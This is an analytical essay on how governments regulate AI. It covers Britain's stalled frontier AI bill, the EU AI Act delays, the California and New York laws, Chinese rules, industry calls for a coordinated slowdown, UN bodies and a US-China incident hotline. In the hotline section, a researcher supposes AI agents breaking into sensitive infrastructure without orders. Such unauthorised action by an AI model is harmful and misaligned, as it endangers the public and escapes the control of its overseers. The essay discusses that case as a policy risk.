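The United States does give up some income over AI by limiting which chips Nvidia, an American company, may sell to China. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened the limits, including those on chips in foreign data centres that Chinese customers rent (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The government accepts the lost sales in order to keep China behind, which is some evidence of how much it thinks an advantage in AI is worth.

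### Britain's missing bill

In February 2025, about 60 countries, including China and India, signed a declaration at an AI summit in Paris, but the United States and Britain refused. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told the summit that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry". A British government spokesman gave almost the opposite reason, saying that the text lacked practical detail on global governance and did too little about the harder questions of national security.

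The refusal to sign is limited evidence that either country put national advantage first. The declaration called for AI to be safe, open and inclusive but imposed no limits, so signing it would not have harmed either country's industry. Vance's speech is better evidence of American motives.

Britain's failure to pass a law on frontier AI is more revealing. Before winning the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. The government's AI policy update of 7 September 2026 still listed no such bill. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI law and a single regulator.

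The Guardian's *UK delays plans to regulate AI as ministers seek to align with Trump administration* (2025) cites Labour sources who said ministers feared making Britain less attractive to AI companies. Prime Minister Keir Starmer had given a different reason the month before, saying that Britain would test and understand AI before regulating it. The government's AI Security Institute tests frontier models before their release and probably knows more about them than any other public body, so it is harder each year to attribute the delay to ignorance. A dispute between technology companies and artists over copyright also delayed legislation, because ministers considered covering copyright and AI regulation in one bill.

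Britain passed its Climate Change Act in 2008 without waiting for larger emitters. Most of the cost would come later. An AI company that disliked a new British law could cancel a planned data centre within months, so ministers had more reason to worry about going first on AI than on climate.

### What did Europe delay?

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, has separate duties for *high-risk* uses of AI, such as choosing job applicants or deciding who gets a loan, and for the *general-purpose* models that underlie chatbots and agents. Only the high-risk duties have had a long delay. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that they will now apply from 2 December 2027 or, for AI built into products such as machinery, from 2 August 2028. The first date is 16 months later than originally planned, and the second is a year later.

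The European Commission's main reason was that the bodies writing the technical standards were badly behind schedule. Companies prove that they comply with such laws largely by following these standards. The Commission also presented the change as part of a wider effort to cut red tape and make European industry more competitive. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 companies, including Airbus, the chip-equipment maker ASML and the French AI developer Mistral, had asked for a two-year pause.

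American pressure is another possible cause. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital rules he thought discriminated against American companies. Similar threats helped delay the carbon price on shipping. But the standards really were late, so the EU might have delayed these duties without any threat.

The delay is also weak evidence about regulation for humanity as a whole. If a faulty program denies a loan to someone in France, the harm occurs in France and soon after the decision. If the EU delayed the rules to put its companies first, it put them ahead of its own citizens, which is closer to the domestic conflict that Aklin and Mildenberger describe than to free riding.

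### Laws without a treaty

The general-purpose rules are a better test, because a dangerous frontier model could harm people anywhere. Developers have had to follow them since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Developers of the most powerful models must test them, reduce any serious risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself and, as a last resort, order the developer to withdraw it from the European market.

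California and New York, two states with a good deal of AI business, have passed narrower laws that also cover catastrophic risks.

| | Start date | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | August 2025, fines from August 2026 | Without undue delay | 3% of worldwide revenue, or €15 million if that is more |
| California | January 2026 | 15 days, or one day if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
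| New York | January 2027 | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

No treaty required any of these laws, and none of them depended on China doing the same. California's is the most striking because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are based there, so the state itself would have lost any business that its law drove away.

But California's law requires little. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, report incidents and protect employees who raise concerns. Most of the leading companies had already published such plans. For a company with revenue of $20 billion a year, the largest fine would be about $1 million in California, compared with $600 million in the EU.

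A year earlier, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had vetoed a stronger bill. It would have required developers to be able to shut down a dangerous model, and it would have let the state sue developers that failed to take reasonable care. OpenAI, Google, Meta and many investors opposed it. Newsom said he objected because the bill covered only the largest models and ignored how people used them, but he also stressed California's lead in the industry. So the state accepted a law that cost the industry little and refused one that would have cost it more, much as a country in the free-riding model makes only the cheapest cuts in its emissions.

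Illinois has also legislated without a treaty. In August 2025 it barred companies from offering therapy by AI, which chiefly protects its own residents.

Strict rules for frontier AI are less of a sacrifice for Europe than they would be for California, because most of the companies that must follow them are American. The EU can count on the Brussels effect to spread some of its rules, while foreign shareholders bear much of the cost. Europeans do lose out in other ways, for example when a company releases a new product there months late or not at all. Mistral must also follow the rules for general-purpose models, and it was among the companies that asked for a pause in the rules.

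### Chinese rules

China began regulating chatbots before either Europe or California. Since August 2023, companies that offer chatbots to the public have had to pass a security assessment, register their models and make sure that the output upholds "core socialist values". Since September 2025 they have also had to label AI-generated images, text and video. Rules on AI that imitates a human companion took effect on 15 July 2026. The South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba decided to disable some of their humanlike agents rather than run them under the new rules.

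The Chinese government has accepted commercial losses from regulating AI, but much of this regulation protects the Communist Party's control over information, which is neither national economic advantage nor concern for humanity. The 2023 rules also exempt systems that a company develops but doesn't offer to the Chinese public, so a laboratory could train a very dangerous model without breaking them.

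Chinese officials do discuss wider dangers. A safety framework they published in September 2025 includes the risk that people could lose control of AI, though it is guidance and carries no penalties. In October 2026 the foreign minister, Wang Yi, called for "globally-applicable rules and standards" and for keeping AI under human control (Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-US joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026)). China might sincerely want such rules, but it would also gain from them if they slowed a rival that is ahead.

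### Do countries wait for their rivals?

Governments have regulated AI without waiting for their rivals to promise to do the same. China adopted rules in 2023 and the EU in 2024, and California passed its law while the US president was trying to stop states from regulating AI.

Rivals' actions still seem to affect how strictly a government regulates and when. Britain delayed its bill within weeks of Trump's return to office, and the EU proposed its own delay ten months after his return. The timing suggests a link, but late technical standards and the copyright dispute would have caused some delay anyway.

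The laws also don't refute the free-riding account, since even a selfish government adopts rules that benefit its own country. A much better test would be a limit that clearly held back a country's own developers while foreign ones carried on, such as a cap on the capability of the systems they may train, but no major jurisdiction has adopted such a limit.

### Companies that want a slower race

In climate politics, the companies that would lose from a rule usually oppose it. Some leaders of AI companies have instead asked for one. In July 2026 the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* brought a call for a coordinated slowdown from people who work in the industry. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposes three steps:

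- Companies let independent evaluators work inside them.
- The leading companies coordinate how fast they develop more powerful systems.
- Governments cooperate worldwide.

Anthropic committed to the first step, the only one a company can take alone. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with Amodei and promised to match the commitment, and Elon Musk posted "Dario is right", according to the news agency ANI. OpenAI had called for mandatory national safety rules three days before the essay appeared.

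These statements weaken the claim that Washington regulates lightly because the industry insists on it, since the industry is divided, even within single companies. OpenAI asks for mandatory rules while its president helps fund a campaign against politicians who support strict ones. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested in September that the industry had no need of a general slowdown. Two months later, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that it was "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people, VOA reports.

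Sceptics can point out that rules may help established companies, because small competitors can less easily afford auditors and lawyers. A company also gains a good reputation by asking for a slowdown that it doesn't expect to happen. But Amodei proposes what a company would want if it feared the race and couldn't safely leave it. Shipowners asked for worldwide carbon rules for a similar reason.

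Even if the companies mean it, competition law makes it difficult for them to agree on a slowdown, because rivals who agree to delay their products can look like a cartel. A government would have to permit or require the slowdown, and it would still have to decide what to do about foreign companies.

### From New Delhi to Geneva

The next AI summit after Paris took place in New Delhi in February 2026. More than 80 countries endorsed its declaration, which relies on voluntary cooperation. They included China and, this time, the United States and Britain. That same week Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, said that his country "totally" rejected global governance of AI.

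His signing the declaration is consistent with his speech, because the declaration doesn't regulate anything. Barrett's theory predicts undemanding agreements of this kind.

The United Nations has created two bodies that could eventually do more. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 experts are to review the evidence on AI every year, and governments are to discuss AI at the Dialogue. The Assembly scheduled the Dialogue's first two meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Neither body can make rules, and the panel may not recommend particular policies or examine military uses of AI.

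Even so, the United States and Paraguay voted against the panel's members when the Assembly approved them in February 2026 by 117 votes to two. An American diplomat called the panel an overreach of the UN's authority. A scientific panel costs American companies almost nothing, so fear of lost business explains the American vote less well than a general dislike of the UN or a worry that an agreed account of the risks would lead to demands for limits. The panel may still help with the lack of scientific agreement, one of the main obstacles to cooperation on AI.

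### A hotline between Washington and Beijing

The most important talks have been between the two leading AI powers, the United States and China. They held their first dialogue on AI during trade talks in New York on 20 September 2026, led by Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier. Bessent proposed a system for alerting each other to AI incidents, but kept limits on chip exports out of the discussion, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. China's Commerce Ministry announced that the two sides had agreed to meet again by the end of November.

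Trump and Xi Jinping confirmed the plan in Washington a few days later. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported both a dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that the White House also promised a meeting by November.

Such a channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. The researcher Christopher LaRoche gave the example of AI agents that break into sensitive Chinese or American infrastructure without orders. The government responsible would need some way to convince the other that this wasn't a deliberate attack. But the channel's usefulness depends on details missing from the September announcements. Stephen Wu, who runs an investment fund, asked whether a stolen model or a market crash would count as an incident, and who would answer at each end.

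Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, set out what the November round might settle. The governments would first agree on which risks count as major. They would then decide which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share and what should happen if one of them failed to report. Setting consequences for failing to report would have moved the arrangement from a telephone line towards an agreement with penalties.

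On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Rubio told reporters the same day that officials had held technical talks but had nothing to announce.

Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent announced the next day that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that no major military operation should begin without a person's involvement. No written statement from the meeting included this agreement, according to VOA. In its account, the Chinese foreign ministry called for keeping AI under human control but mentioned no limits on weapons, as Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out. Biden and Xi had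 already agreed in 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

It is less clear whether the formal dialogue met by its deadline. United Daily News, a Taiwanese outlet, reported that the governments had confirmed it for the 27th, and on 24 November Abiri wrote in the Chinese magazine Caixin that it was still due that month. There is no confirmation that it took place, and no known result from it. The understanding on military AI is the only product of the November talks that either government has described. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither has explained how the understanding would work or be monitored.

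Keeping to this understanding could require a real sacrifice from the two countries, because a person takes longer than a machine to approve an attack. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's army wants to use AI to make decisions faster than its opponents. The American defence department announced an Autonomous Warfare Command in September. Each country would therefore have some reason to cheat and no way to catch the other. The size of the sacrifice also depends on what counts as human involvement, since a commander who approves a whole operation in the morning gives up much less speed than one who must confirm every strike.

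The hotline requires less of the two countries, since neither has to slow its developers, and both gain from avoiding a war over a misunderstanding. It resembles the duty to report nuclear accidents that governments accepted after Chernobyl. Bessent said the understanding had "nothing to do with competition" and that the United States must stay ahead. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, another American think tank, thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him more willing to talk, but that an arms control treaty for AI is very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

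### What voters say about AI rules

Politicians who resist international rules on AI can't easily claim that their voters want them to. For *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), Nicole Gillespie, Steven Lockey and colleagues at the University of Melbourne and the consultancy KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. About 70% thought AI needed regulation, and 76% wanted international laws to be part of it.

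Such answers are easy to give when the question includes no drawback. Gallup included one in a 2025 survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American group that promotes technological competition with China, by asking Americans whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this meant developing AI more slowly. Some 80% said yes, and only 9% preferred faster development. However, "more slowly" is vaguer than "more slowly than China", which is the drawback that American officials talk about.

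International rules also require people to trust foreign governments. In *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whom they trusted to regulate AI well. Across those countries, a median of 55% trusted their own government, 53% the European Union, 37% the United States and 27% China. Support for a treaty in general may therefore shrink once voters learn that it depends on promises from the United States and China, unless inspectors can check that those promises are kept.

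AI has been a deciding issue in few elections so far. As with disaster prevention, a politician may gain little from supporting a policy that most voters favour but few consider when voting, while a well-funded opponent of that policy can badly hurt her chances in a close race.
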